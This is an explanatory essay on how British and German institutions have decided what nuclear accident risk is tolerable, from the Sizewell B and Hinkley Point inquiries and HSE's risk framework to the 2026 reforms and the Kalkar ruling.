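Layfield gave his report of about 3,000 pages to the minister, Walker, in December 1986, and Walker published it the next month. Layfield found that the country needed a new power station, that a pressurized water reactor was likely to be the cheapest, and that the national need outweighed the damage to a protected coast. Walker told the Commons that Layfield had "good confidence" that Sizewell B was "sufficiently safe to be tolerable" (Hansard, 1987). Layfield recommended consent for the station but not for a second access road.

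The word "tolerable" ties the finding on safety to the finding on need, because people tolerate a risk in return for a benefit. If Sizewell B was not the cheapest way to supply the electricity, the case for tolerating its risk was weaker, even if the plant was well engineered.

The economic finding was the less secure of the two. Layfield found that the CEGB had significantly overestimated future oil and coal prices, but he still thought nuclear power was cheaper, partly on the advice of the Cambridge Energy Research Group. Fuel prices then fell, and by February 1987 the same group reported that, under a broad range of assumptions, nuclear power was unlikely to bring substantial economic benefits. Walker replied that he had tested the case against much lower coal prices and that Sizewell B was still the cheapest option.

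Kay argues that the station would have been uneconomic even if wholesale electricity had cost twice as much. By his account, this came out three years later, when the government prepared to sell the industry and directors became personally liable for what they told investors. He admits he has the benefit of hindsight, but says people could have foreseen the relevant changes in 1987.

The Chernobyl accident happened after the hearings and before the report. Layfield considered only the evidence he had already received, and Walker did not reopen the inquiry. The chief inspector of nuclear installations advised Walker that the Soviet reactor was of a different type and more weakly regulated, and that the accident gave no reason to change Layfield's conclusions. The objectors had no chance to cross-examine the chief inspector on that advice.

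Layfield's most lasting finding was that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He also wrote that people had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. According to HSE, experts had until then treated industrial risk as largely a matter for themselves, and some thought public discussion of it only provoked objections. Layfield asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, beginning with a document that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on.

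The MP Simon Hughes asked whether the minister would wait for the results of that consultation before deciding on Sizewell B. A junior minister said it would be improper to comment, according to Hansard (1987). Walker gave his consent on March 12, 1987, and HSE published its document in February 1988, so the government asked the public what risk was tolerable eleven months after accepting the risk from Sizewell B. Layfield had also judged the station tolerable on his own reading of the evidence before recommending that the public be asked what they thought.

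Parliament's role was also limited. The Commons debated the report in February on a motion to adjourn, which lets members discuss a subject without deciding it. The former energy secretary Tony Benn protested that a decision this large belonged to Parliament and needed a vote.

### Hinkley Point C and the guidelines

Michael Barnes, another barrister, was the inspector at Hinkley Point, and the objectors included the Consortium of Opposing Local Authorities. Unlike the Sizewell objectors, the objectors at Hinkley Point had a published statement of the risk levels the regulator considered tolerable.

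HSE gave evidence on its document, so objectors could ask the officials who had drafted it how they arrived at their risk levels. No elected politician appeared to defend imposing those levels. Hansard (1989) records that in February 1989 the energy secretary declined to submit evidence on tolerability for cross-examination, and that his deputy pointed to HSE's evidence instead. The government also declined to give evidence on plutonium production and radioactive waste, beyond providing a witness who clarified existing policy.

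According to HSE, Barnes examined the document closely and largely accepted it as a clear and accurate account of the risks and the standards applied to them. When HSE revised the document in 1992, it took into account his observations on the standards for a station at Hinkley Point, as well as comments from the public. The government also published certain data on plutonium production, as Barnes had recommended.

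John Wakeham, the energy secretary, approved Hinkley Point C in a written answer on September 6, 1990. According to Hansard (1990), he made its funding depend on the outcome of a 1994 review of nuclear policy, which he had announced in November 1989 as the inquiry was ending. The CEGB's successor never built the station because of its cost, although an inspector and a minister had both found its risk tolerable.

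### Did the inquiries change any risk decision?

There is a good case that the Sizewell B inquiry changed the CEGB's behavior. *Institutional adaptation in the UK nuclear technology industry* finds that the CEGB revised its plans for managing the project and choosing future reactors in response to criticism at Sizewell, and that the handling of site licensing also changed. According to Hansard (1987), the inspectorate wrote two of Layfield's recommendations into the station's license conditions, and the CEGB agreed to publish most of its safety report. O'Riordan welcomed Layfield's proposal that Parliament scrutinize the arrangements for coping with human error, according to The Scientist's *Panel backs new British reactor*.

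The other reading is that the inquiries mainly gave legitimacy to a choice already made. In 1979, before the CEGB had applied, the cabinet approved a program to start one nuclear station a year for ten years from 1982, according to The Spectator's *Decide for Sizewell* (1987). A junior minister said the inquiry would ensure that the government got the decision right and that people saw it had. Kay thinks the inquiry may have served a purpose if the aim was to let protesters imagine they had had their say, but he calls it a waste of time and money as an assessment of costs and benefits.

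On the narrow question of acceptable risk, the second reading fits better. Neither inspector recommended refusing a station on safety grounds, and the accident target remained the CEGB's own after the Sizewell inquiry. The work on the pressure vessel did raise standards, but ONR credits several review groups and the licensing process as well as the period of the inquiry, so it is hard to say how much cross-examination contributed.

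Kay's verdict is still too harsh, because he judges the inquiry as economic analysis. Without Layfield, HSE might not have published its levels of tolerable risk for years. HSE soon applied the same approach to other hazardous industries, and British nuclear regulators still use it. The inquiry had little effect on the Sizewell B decision, but it forced officials to state the basis for later ones.

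### Planning consent since 2008

After Walker announced his decision, a Conservative MP asked him to confine future inquiries to local issues. Parliament largely did this in the Planning Act 2008, which separated the questions that Layfield had considered together.

Ministers now use a national policy statement to decide whether the country needs nuclear power, after public consultation and scrutiny in Parliament. The Commons voted to approve the 2011 statement, which listed Hinkley Point among eight potentially suitable sites. MPs had no such vote on Sizewell B, so the new system gives decisions about need a stronger democratic basis. But inspectors examining a particular station can disregard any argument against the policy.

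ONR decides questions of nuclear safety. Under the policy, planning inspectors should assume that ONR will do its job properly, so an objector who doubts the safety of the pressure vessel has to raise the issue with ONR, which doesn't hold public hearings with cross-examination.

The inspectors deal mainly with local effects such as traffic, noise and wildlife. They have at most six months, work largely from written evidence and ask most of the questions themselves. They allow cross-examination only when they think it necessary to test the evidence or give someone a fair chance to put their case.

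The present Hinkley Point C, a project of the French company EDF, went through this system. Inspectors examined it for six months in 2012, and the minister approved it in March 2013. ONR had completed its assessment of the reactor design in December 2012, so the minister, unlike Walker in 1987, knew the regulator's conclusions before deciding. The public could send in comments on the design but could not question ONR's experts the way objectors had questioned their predecessors. Irish and Austrian objectors later challenged the project in court on other grounds.

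A third decision, known as "regulatory justification", comes closest to a direct ruling on acceptable risk. A minister must decide whether the benefits of a type of reactor outweigh the harm its radiation may do to health. The rules allow for an inquiry, and a letter in the New Statesman (2010) called for an independent one, arguing that the government had not resolved questions about waste, radiation and possible attacks. Ministers approved Hinkley's reactor type that autumn without an inquiry.

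### What objectors can contest in 2026

| Question | Who decides | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the country need nuclear power? | Ministers, in a policy statement | Comment on the draft |
| Do the benefits of this reactor type outweigh the radiation risk? | A minister | Comment, or ask for an inquiry |
| Is the design safe enough? | ONR | Send comments |
| Should the station be built here, and on what conditions? | A minister, after an examination | Give evidence to the inspectors |

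All four decisions are also open to judicial review, in which a court considers whether the decision was lawful but not whether the risk is too high.

In July 2022 a minister approved Sizewell C, a twin of Hinkley Point C, against the advice of five inspectors, who were concerned that EDF had not secured a permanent water supply. The local MP, Thérèse Coffey, said the decision surprised her and noted that the 2008 Act provides no formal appeal. Together Against Sizewell C, a campaign group, challenged the approval over the water supply and lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal.

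In a later case the group, known as TASC, argued that the station might need extra flood barriers that the inspectors had never examined. Both ONR and planners have an interest in flood barriers, because they protect the reactor and change the coast. If engineers decide on the barriers after the examination, objectors may never get to address them.

Ministers have since narrowed some of these routes. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 ended developers' legal duty to consult before applying, and it stops claimants from appealing when a High Court judge finds their case totally without merit. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, sets out further plans:

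- to ask early for a single decision that light water reactors, the family that includes Sizewell B, are justified;
- to revise the limit on how many people may live near a new station, so that more sites qualify;
- to change the rules that protect people who bring environmental cases from high legal costs;
- to compensate some developers for losses if a court challenge to their planning consent succeeds;
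- to extend the new restrictions on judicial review to environmental permits and nuclear site licenses.

The government argues that opponents can challenge the same project at one regulatory stage after another, and that delay costs money and increases carbon emissions. Some of the plans need legislation, and ministers aim to complete them by the end of 2027.

The population limit is a decision about societal risk, since it affects how many people a large accident could harm. Ministers will set it in a policy statement, and objectors can't reopen it when a developer picks a site. The plan for site licenses may matter even more, because ONR decides on accident risk when it licenses a station. It does so without a hearing, so an objector can force it to defend that decision in public only through judicial review.

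## Britain's tolerability-of-risk framework

In 1988, HSE published the document that Layfield had requested, which gave figures for how much risk a nuclear power station may impose on its workers and neighbors. HSE revised the document in 1992.

The framework has three regions. A risk in the top region is intolerable, and HSE would not allow it in any ordinary circumstances. A risk in the bottom region is "broadly acceptable", so the regulator need not ask for further precautions. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For HSE, tolerating a risk meant living with it for the sake of a benefit while expecting someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible, whereas accepting a risk meant taking it more or less as it is.

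### The numbers and where they came from

| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | HSE's justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most a worker should bear | Matches the riskier jobs in risky industries, such as roofing and work at the coal face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Ten times lower than for workers, and equal to the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
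| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | New stations can broadly achieve it |
| 1 in 1 million | Top of the broadly acceptable region | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

The limit for workers comes from accident statistics. HSE found that a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. This reasoning again relies on revealed preference, but a roofer may take a dangerous job only because he can't find a safer one.

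HSE set the limit for the public at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, a tenth of the limit for workers. Workers know about the risk and have some choice about taking it, while neighbors have no choice, and some are especially susceptible to radiation. These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they don't explain the factor of ten. HSE noted that the limit happened to match the risk of dying on the roads, at a time when traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain. Road deaths have since fallen to about 1,600 a year, or roughly 1 in 40,000 people, so the limit is now about four times the road risk.

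Michael Barnes, the Hinkley Point inspector, thought nobody living near the proposed station should bear a risk above 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted this figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all industries. Barnes had also suggested that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make that a standard because a company could lower the average, without protecting anyone, by counting office staff who receive almost no radiation.

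HSE estimated that most people near a station would face a risk of about 1 in a million a year, from normal operation and accidents together. A handful might face slightly more than 1 in 100,000. The American objectives, based on 0.1 percent of existing death rates, allow about 2.5 in a million a year, but that figure is an average over the people living nearby.

All these comparisons count every death equally. Radiation usually kills through a cancer that appears decades later, and HSE put the typical loss at 15 years of life, against 35 for a fatal accident. Counting the deaths equally therefore makes radiation look somewhat worse than it is. However, the figures also leave out nonfatal injuries and illnesses.

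### "Reasonably practicable" and "gross disproportion"

The rule for the middle region is older than nuclear power. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed him. The law then excused a mine owner if preventing the danger had not been reasonably practicable. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and escaped liability only by showing that these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

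Parliament used the same standard in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to HSE's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear plants* (1992), an operator must therefore keep adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they would avert, so a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth is still required.

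A worked comparison needs a price for preventing a death. In 1992 the Department of Transport used £660,000 when it appraised road schemes, a figure based on research at the very bottom of the range. HSE treated it as a minimum and thought that dreaded or involuntary risks might justify more. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant, and that a modification would cut each person's yearly risk of death from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 for 25 years. Ignoring discounting, the calculation is:

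1. Deaths averted: 1,000 × 0.00002 × 25 = 0.5.
2. Value of the modification: 0.5 × £660,000 = £330,000.
3. Highest cost the operator must bear, if "gross" means more than three times the value: £990,000.

If the modification costs £800,000, an American regulator weighing costs and benefits evenly could not order it as an improvement beyond adequate protection. A British operator would have to make it, unless "gross" means more than twice the value of the benefit. In that case the operator would not have to spend more than £660,000 and could decline.

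No court had set a multiplier, so the factor of three is invented. HSE wrote that neither the regulator nor the companies wanted a fixed one, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers, but it said the multiplier should rise with the risk. An operator just under the limit must spend heavily even for a marginal reduction in risk, while one near the bottom of the middle region may not have to spend anything.

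In practice, inspectors seldom compared costs and benefits numerically. HSE gave two reasons: the probabilities of severe accidents were too uncertain, and inspectors usually raised concerns for designers to solve instead of ordering particular devices, so nobody could say afterwards what a concern had cost. Inspectors relied more on what good engineers already did elsewhere. This works well for familiar equipment, but an improvement at one plant can become expected at the next even if nobody has checked that it was worth the money.

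Cost-benefit analysis also adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. HSE mentioned that the French electricity company gave communities near its nuclear stations cheaper power and subsidized local amenities, but did not propose this for Britain.

### Accidents that kill many people

HSE also looked for a limit on large accidents, and used two hazards on the Thames for comparison. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to ensure that a freak tide would overtop it less than once in 1,000 years. At the oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island, safety improvements had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE concluded that society would tolerate a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year where it had little choice, but could reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power,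 which it could refuse.

In 1988 HSE suggested that a risk of one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be barely tolerable for an entire program of modern reactors. In 1992 it replaced this limit with one for each plant, explaining that nobody knew what risks future designs would carry and that ministers would decide on new stations one at a time.

The 1992 revision also sharply raised HSE's estimate of the accident risk from a program of reactors. In 1988 HSE had thought that 20 modern reactors were roughly ten times less likely than Canvey Island to cause an accident of comparable size. After taking more account of human error, it thought that a program of 20 to 50 reactors was about as likely as Canvey to kill hundreds of people. If Canvey's chance is taken as 1 in 5,000 a year, the estimate for 20 reactors rose from 1 in 50,000, well within the 1988 limit, to as much as 1 in 5,000,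 twice the limit. The figures are very rough, and HSE did not give them as a reason for dropping the limit. But a limit on the whole program, unlike a limit on each plant, would have become harder to meet with each new station.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE extended the framework to other industries. It proposed that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated chance at a site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE again took the frequency from Canvey Island, where it treated the risk as one society had shown it would tolerate, though the residents had never voted on it.

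The British regulator also restricts how many people may live near a reactor. *Too Close To Home* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains the test. Officials draw rings around the site out to 30 kilometers, divide them into twelve slices and give more weight to nearby residents, who would receive higher doses. The site fails if the weighted population exceeds the equivalent of 5,000 people per square kilometer in any slice, or 1,000 across the whole circle. At 1,000 per square kilometer, about 2.8 million people would live within 30 kilometers. The firm complains that these benchmarks reflect the regulator's view of acceptable risk, which the firm calls an inherently political judgment.

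### How inspectors use the framework

Inspectors work from a more detailed document, the Safety Assessment Principles, which the nuclear inspectorate first published in 1979. The 1992 edition turned the framework's upper boundary into "basic safety limits" and its lower boundary into "basic safety objectives". According to HSE, a proposed plant had to meet the limits before the inspectorate would consider licensing it. The operator then had to reduce the risk further under ALARP. Once the plant met the objectives, inspectors did not need to seek more improvements, because their time was better spent elsewhere.

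ONR took over the principles from HSE and has kept this structure. These are the main accident figures in a draft revision, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026):

| Measure | Limit, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person's risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents giving someone off site 100 to 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
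| Accidents giving someone off site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents killing 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The two rows on doses resemble the later versions of Farmer's line, but they apply to the total frequency of all accidents in each range.

The limit in the last row is much stricter than the general criterion of 2001. If doubling the deaths halves the permitted frequency, the 2001 criterion would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people, ten times the nuclear limit. The nuclear figure also counts cancers that appear years later. But ten sites exactly at the nuclear limit would together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, which is the limit HSE once suggested for the whole country.

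ONR tells inspectors that the risk framework has no legal status, and its "limits" are less strict than the word suggests. An existing plant above a limit may keep running if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk later. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down. This flexibility is hard to avoid when a reactor from the 1970s has to meet standards written decades later, but it means that the decision to close a plant above a limit depends partly on the cost of reducing the risk.

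The chapter on risk in the 2026 draft does not mention Barnes's benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new stations.

### Who authorized the figures

The 1974 Act sets no numerical limits on risk. It gave responsibility for industrial safety to a Health and Safety Commission, whose nine members represented employers, workers, local authorities and the public, under a chairman appointed by a minister. The Commission appointed the three people who formally made up HSE. A working group under HSE's director general, John Rimington, drew up the risk figures with help from outside specialists.

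HSE published the proposed risk levels as a discussion document and asked for comments by May 6, 1988, according to Hansard (1988). Hansard (1988) records that 24 organizations and individuals had replied by July, far fewer than the number of letters objecting to Sizewell B alone. The Commission also consulted its Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, which thought the levels should be tolerable for the existing and planned pressurized water reactors, provided that strict regulation continued. The Commission agreed, and its chairman wrote to the energy secretary and the Scottish secretary on July 26. The next day the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, described all this in a written answer to an MP.

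Parliament seems never to have voted on the figures. HSE ended its 1992 revision by saying, reasonably, that Parliament and the public, not the regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks, but nobody asked Parliament to do so.

The limit that protects residents most directly, the level of risk that no benefit could justify, has the weakest basis in legislation of any part of the framework. The Act's general duty supports the middle region, and the courts have explained what that duty means, but the Act does not include an upper limit. The regulator can enforce one because it decides whether to license a plant, and on what conditions. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), written by barristers, notes that even the choice of license conditions is at ONR's discretion.

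HSE gave the public reasons for its numbers in plain language and published every comment it received. It also showed its comparisons, so readers could see where they were weak. This openness was an advantage, but readers could only send in criticisms, which HSE was free to reject.

### The Taskforce and the government's reply

In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to review how Britain regulates civil and military nuclear work. It reported that November with 47 recommendations. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), which carries ONR's account, says the central finding was that the system had more process than the risks warranted. At a House of Commons committee hearing, the chair summarized part of the argument by saying that, with nothing pushing the other way, higher standards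 become entrenched and people reduce risks beyond what is proportionate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government, "not individual regulators", must define the national standard for the tolerability of risk. According to Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform*, the Taskforce also suggested a new commission whose tasks would include defining acceptable levels of risk.

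The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 but did not set a standard itself. It promised an independent expert panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies the framework and to define its terms more clearly. The panel would not review the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk. Regulators would "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's conclusions, and ministers would take further action if the result fell short of what the Taskforce wanted. The government also agreed to create the commission, but described its job as settling disagreements between regulators.

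The government's main example was the objective for radiation from a site's normal operation. ONR's guidance set this objective at 0.02 millisieverts a year for a member of the public. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government argued that such a low target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

The target of 0.02 millisieverts can be reconstructed from HSE's rate of 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people for each millisievert. At that rate, 0.02 millisieverts carries a risk of 1 in a million, the upper limit of the broadly acceptable region. The government wanted a higher number but had ruled out changing the framework or the linear model, which together produce 0.02. Under the linear model, the upgrades would also have a very small health benefit.

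### ONR's new "focus levels"

ONR started revising its principles in September 2025, before the Taskforce's final report, according to ONR (2025). It opened a consultation on July 27, 2026. In *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR describes the consultation as progress on the Taskforce's call to revise the tolerability of risk.

The draft replaces the basic safety objectives with "regulatory focus levels". ONR (2026) says these are not targets for operators and only show where inspectors should direct their attention. Several of the yearly doses also rise:

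| Dose in millisieverts | Old objective | New focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public, normal operation | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Employee who does not work with radiation | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For accidents that a plant's design must be able to handle, the off-site figure rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts.

At the same rate of cancers, 0.1 millisieverts a year carries a risk of 5 in a million. Yet in the draft, ONR still puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million and says that the focus level marks it. ONR explains that it judged 0.1 millisieverts to be proportionate after considering the doses that people near existing and modern sites might receive and how accurately anyone can measure them. That may well be sensible, since 0.1 millisieverts is less than 4 percent of the average yearly dose. If 1,000 people received it every year for 60 years, the linear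 model predicts 0.3 deaths, compared with 0.06 at the old objective. But ONR could have said openly that it now considers a risk of 5 in a million broadly acceptable.

The instruction to inspectors has also changed, from "need not" seek improvements below the objective in 1992 to "should not" seek them below the focus level in the draft. An operator's duty under the 1974 Act would still apply below that level, but ONR would not normally press the operator to do more.

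The consultation closed on September 18, and ONR plans to publish the final principles by the end of the year. As of late November 2026, neither the principles nor the consultation results appear to be public.

The expert panel was due to report by June, but ONR was still waiting for its findings at the end of July, and no report appears to have been published since. ONR said it would update the risk framework once it had the findings. It has also said it is open to another revision after 2026 if some matters take longer.

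### Defining "gross disproportion" in law

The UK government has also promised to define gross disproportion in legislation for nuclear employers. It said it would consult by the summer, keep the current level of protection and finish before the end of 2026. No consultation seems to have appeared by late November.

A definition could matter more than the new dose figures. In the worked comparison above, the operator's duty to make an £800,000 modification depended on whether the factor was two or three. A fixed factor would let companies know in advance what they must spend. If it were in an Act, MPs could vote for the first time on how far British law should favor safety over cost. A fixed factor would also stop inspectors from demanding proportionately more as a risk approaches the limit, unless the definition allowed for that.

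In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) notes that the Supreme Court examined the test in 2011. Nail expects the Taskforce's recommendation to have effects well beyond the nuclear industry, since the same test applies to other employers. If Parliament defines it only for nuclear work, a reactor and a chemical plant could face different standards under the same Act.

### The regulator's and the critics' replies

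ONR has welcomed the reforms. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, said in ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* that the regulator understood the national priorities, including economic growth and the nuclear deterrent, and had to "think and do things differently". He added that ONR's core mission was still to protect society. In its corporate plan, ONR (2026) likewise calls its commitment to safety paramount and its decisions independent.

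Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex disagree with the whole program. In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that it rests on assumption instead of evidence, plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect military needs are a less visible motive, because civil nuclear work helps sustain the industry that builds Britain's submarines. They say the policy still appears to stand now that Andy Burnham has succeeded Starmer as prime minister.

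Their complaint about alternatives matters here, as it did at Sizewell, because the case for tolerating a risk is weaker if something safer can provide the same benefit at a similar cost. But delaying a reactor can also do harm if fossil fuels supply the electricity in the meantime.

ONR's independence is a separate concern. The government plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further its goals for growth, climate and national security. A Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel, separate from the panel on tolerability, already checks whether regulators are delivering the reforms. The nuclear minister, Patrick Vallance, chairs it, and Finnerty is a member. Its terms of reference, DESNZ's *Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel*, make it advisory and require a clear separation from regulatory decisions. That should keep ministers out of individual licensing decisions, but it gives less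 protection to the general standards, because changing how regulators treat risk is one of the reforms the panel was set up to advance.

The Taskforce was right that a regulator should not have to decide alone what level of risk is tolerable, and HSE had said much the same in 1992. But ministers who want more reactors built quickly have an interest in a lenient limit, as the AEC did. They could reduce this conflict of interest by proposing a figure to Parliament and defending it there. So far they have asked experts to clarify the existing terms, and ONR has drafted the new figures itself.

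## Germany's Kalkar ruling

In 1978 Germany's highest court ruled on which decisions about nuclear risk parliament must make itself. The case began with Josef Maas, who owned a farm within a mile of the planned site of the SNR-300, a plutonium-fueled fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, on the lower Rhine. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first of many partial construction permits, and Maas sued to have the permit revoked.

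An administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed his suit in 1973, but the appeal court in Münster thought plutonium had such serious implications for public safety and civil rights that parliament had to set more specific criteria for breeders than those in the Atomic Energy Act. Parliament had passed the Act in 1959. Germany's breeder project started only in 1960, according to *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs* (Marth, 1994), a history by a participant who strongly supported the project. In August 1977 the Münster judges suspended the case and referred the Act to the Federal Constitutional Court. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) summarizes their decision as finding that the Act violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it allowed breeders.

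### What parliament has to decide

On August 8, 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1*. The court held that parliament does not have to make every far-reaching decision. The government and the courts also have democratic legitimacy under the constitution, even though voters directly elect only members of parliament. But under the essentiality doctrine, parliament itself must make the decisions that are essential to citizens' basic rights. How much it has to settle depends on the subject and on how deeply the rules affect those rights.

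The judges held that parliament had to decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision affects citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions so widely. Parliament also had to set the basic rules for licensing. The judges found that it had done both in the Atomic Energy Act, and that the Act covered breeder reactors. Parliament did not have to declare that it accepted the particular risks of a breeder, and it bore the political responsibility for the consequences whether or not it did so.

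The Act's safety standard was harder to defend because its wording is so open. The authorities may license a plant only if the operator takes every precaution against damage that is necessary under the "state of science and technology". The judges compared this phrase with two weaker ones in German law. A law that refers to "generally recognized technical rules" requires only what most practitioners accept, so it lags behind new technology. A law that refers to the "state of the art" can require measures that are not yet generally accepted. The Atomic Energy Act goes further. Ernst Benda, the court's president, who had not sat in the case, explained the difference in a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981). If a precaution is necessary according to the latest science and engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the license.

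The judges considered the open wording an advantage because it requires more protection as knowledge advances, without a new vote in parliament. They called this the "dynamic protection" of basic rights and thought rigid rules would be a step backwards for safety. American courts had accepted an equally open phrase, "adequate protection", mainly out of deference to the agency that applied it.

According to the judges, the Act leaves the executive to decide what kinds of risk are acceptable, and how much. It does not require certainty that no accident will happen. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the harm would be. Benda traced this second rule to German police law, where a smaller chance of harm justifies action if the harm would be greater. The rule follows the same principle as Farmer's line, but the judges did not say how much rarer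 a worse accident has to be.

Parliament's 1959 decision was also not final, because the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider a law if new developments undermine its basis. The judges saw no such duty yet, because Kalkar was a prototype and parliament would not decide on the industrial use of breeders before the 1990s. They wrote that only the future would show whether breeders were useful or harmful. Until then, the choice was for elected politicians to make, since courts had no legal criteria for making it.

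### Practical reason and residual risk

The German constitution obliges the state to protect life and health, so a neighbor can argue that the state may not license a plant that might kill him. The judges replied that requiring absolute certainty that there is no danger would ban most technology. Such a requirement would also be beyond the limits of human knowledge, since they described knowledge as only ever the latest state of "unrefuted possible error".

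The court adopted a test proposed by the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer, the standard of practical reason. Under this test, the authorities may license a plant if damage is "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. The remaining uncertainty, called the residual risk, comes from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens have to bear it as a normal burden of living in society.

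German lawyers commonly divide hazards into three categories, which Benda also found in the ruling. The judges said nothing directly about cost, so the last column follows a proposal by Breuer and another scholar, Peter Marburger:

| Category | What it covers | What the operator must do | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Harm that is sufficiently likely | Prevent it | None |
| Risk | Harm that is unlikely but cannot be ruled out | Take precautions | Precautions must be economically reasonable |
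| Residual risk | Harm that is practically excluded | Nothing more | Does not arise |

Benda thought the proposal was constitutionally defensible, but he admitted that practical reason cannot supply a sure boundary between risk and residual risk, because drawing that boundary is a value judgment. One official might call an accident practically excluded at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and another only at 1 in 10 million. Both could cite the ruling, although the first would be accepting a thousand times as much risk.

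Later courts mostly used the concept of residual risk to limit what neighbors could demand. In a 1980 case about the Stade reactor, near Hamburg, the Federal Administrative Court held that the required precautions extend only as far as the government's dose limits, and that any radiation risk remaining within those limits is residual. The limits for routine emissions were based on a dose of 30 millirem, or 0.3 millisieverts, a year. At the rate of fatal cancers that Britain's HSE used, that dose carries a risk of 1.5 in 100,000 a year, which is more than Michael Barnes thought any neighbor of Hinkley Point should bear. Operators still had to reduce doses below the limits where they could.

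In 1984 the administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed Maas's suits against all the Kalkar permits up to 1982. The hearing had focused on how violently the reactor's core might explode. According to Marth, the court held that nobody could demand a complete physical account of such an accident, free of uncertain estimates, because such a demand would ignore the limits of human perception. The following year, in a case about a reactor planned at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that assessing the risk was the executive's job and that judges could not substitute their own assessment.

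Courts have not always let the authorities dismiss a danger as residual risk. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court refused to treat a terrorist attack on the spent-fuel store at the Brunsbüttel plant, on the Elbe, as a residual risk that a neighbor could not contest. In 2013 another court annulled the store's license because the authorities had not examined such attacks properly. By contrast, an American court had let the AEC disregard the possibility of an enemy attack on Turkey Point.

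### Did parliament really decide?

The Constitutional Court held that only parliament may allow nuclear power, but did not require it to specify how much risk it was allowing. The size of that risk is arguably the most important part of the decision for a farmer living within a mile of the plant. The ruling leaves it to officials to determine, and they rely heavily on specialist committees. Benda pointed out that these committees lack direct democratic legitimacy, even though the rules they write largely determine what counts as the state of technology.

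The judges argued that fixed rules would freeze safety at the level of the day parliament voted. This is convincing for rules about equipment. If parliament had specified a reactor's shutdown system in 1959, the specification would have been out of date long before anyone applied to build at Kalkar. A numerical limit on accident frequency would also have been hard to enforce in 1978, when the Lewis group in the United States questioned the best available estimates.

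The defense is weaker as an argument against an upper limit on risk. Such a limit doesn't tell engineers what to build, and parliament could combine it with a duty to do better whenever knowledge allows. German radiation protection already combined dose limits with a duty to stay below them where possible, although the limits were in a government ordinance and not in an act of parliament. The judges may well have been right that the constitution does not require a number, but they treated rigid rules and an open phrase as the only options, when parliament could have used a limit and the open phrase together.

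As a compromise, Benda suggested that if parliament could not set the content of safety standards, it should at least legislate on who sits on the expert committees and how they work, so that courts could check the procedure. He wanted the committees to have a balanced range of specialists, including some with minority opinions, and not representatives of groups in society, because that would create a rival parliament. Citizens would have known who was choosing the level of risk, but members of parliament would have had no say in what that level was.

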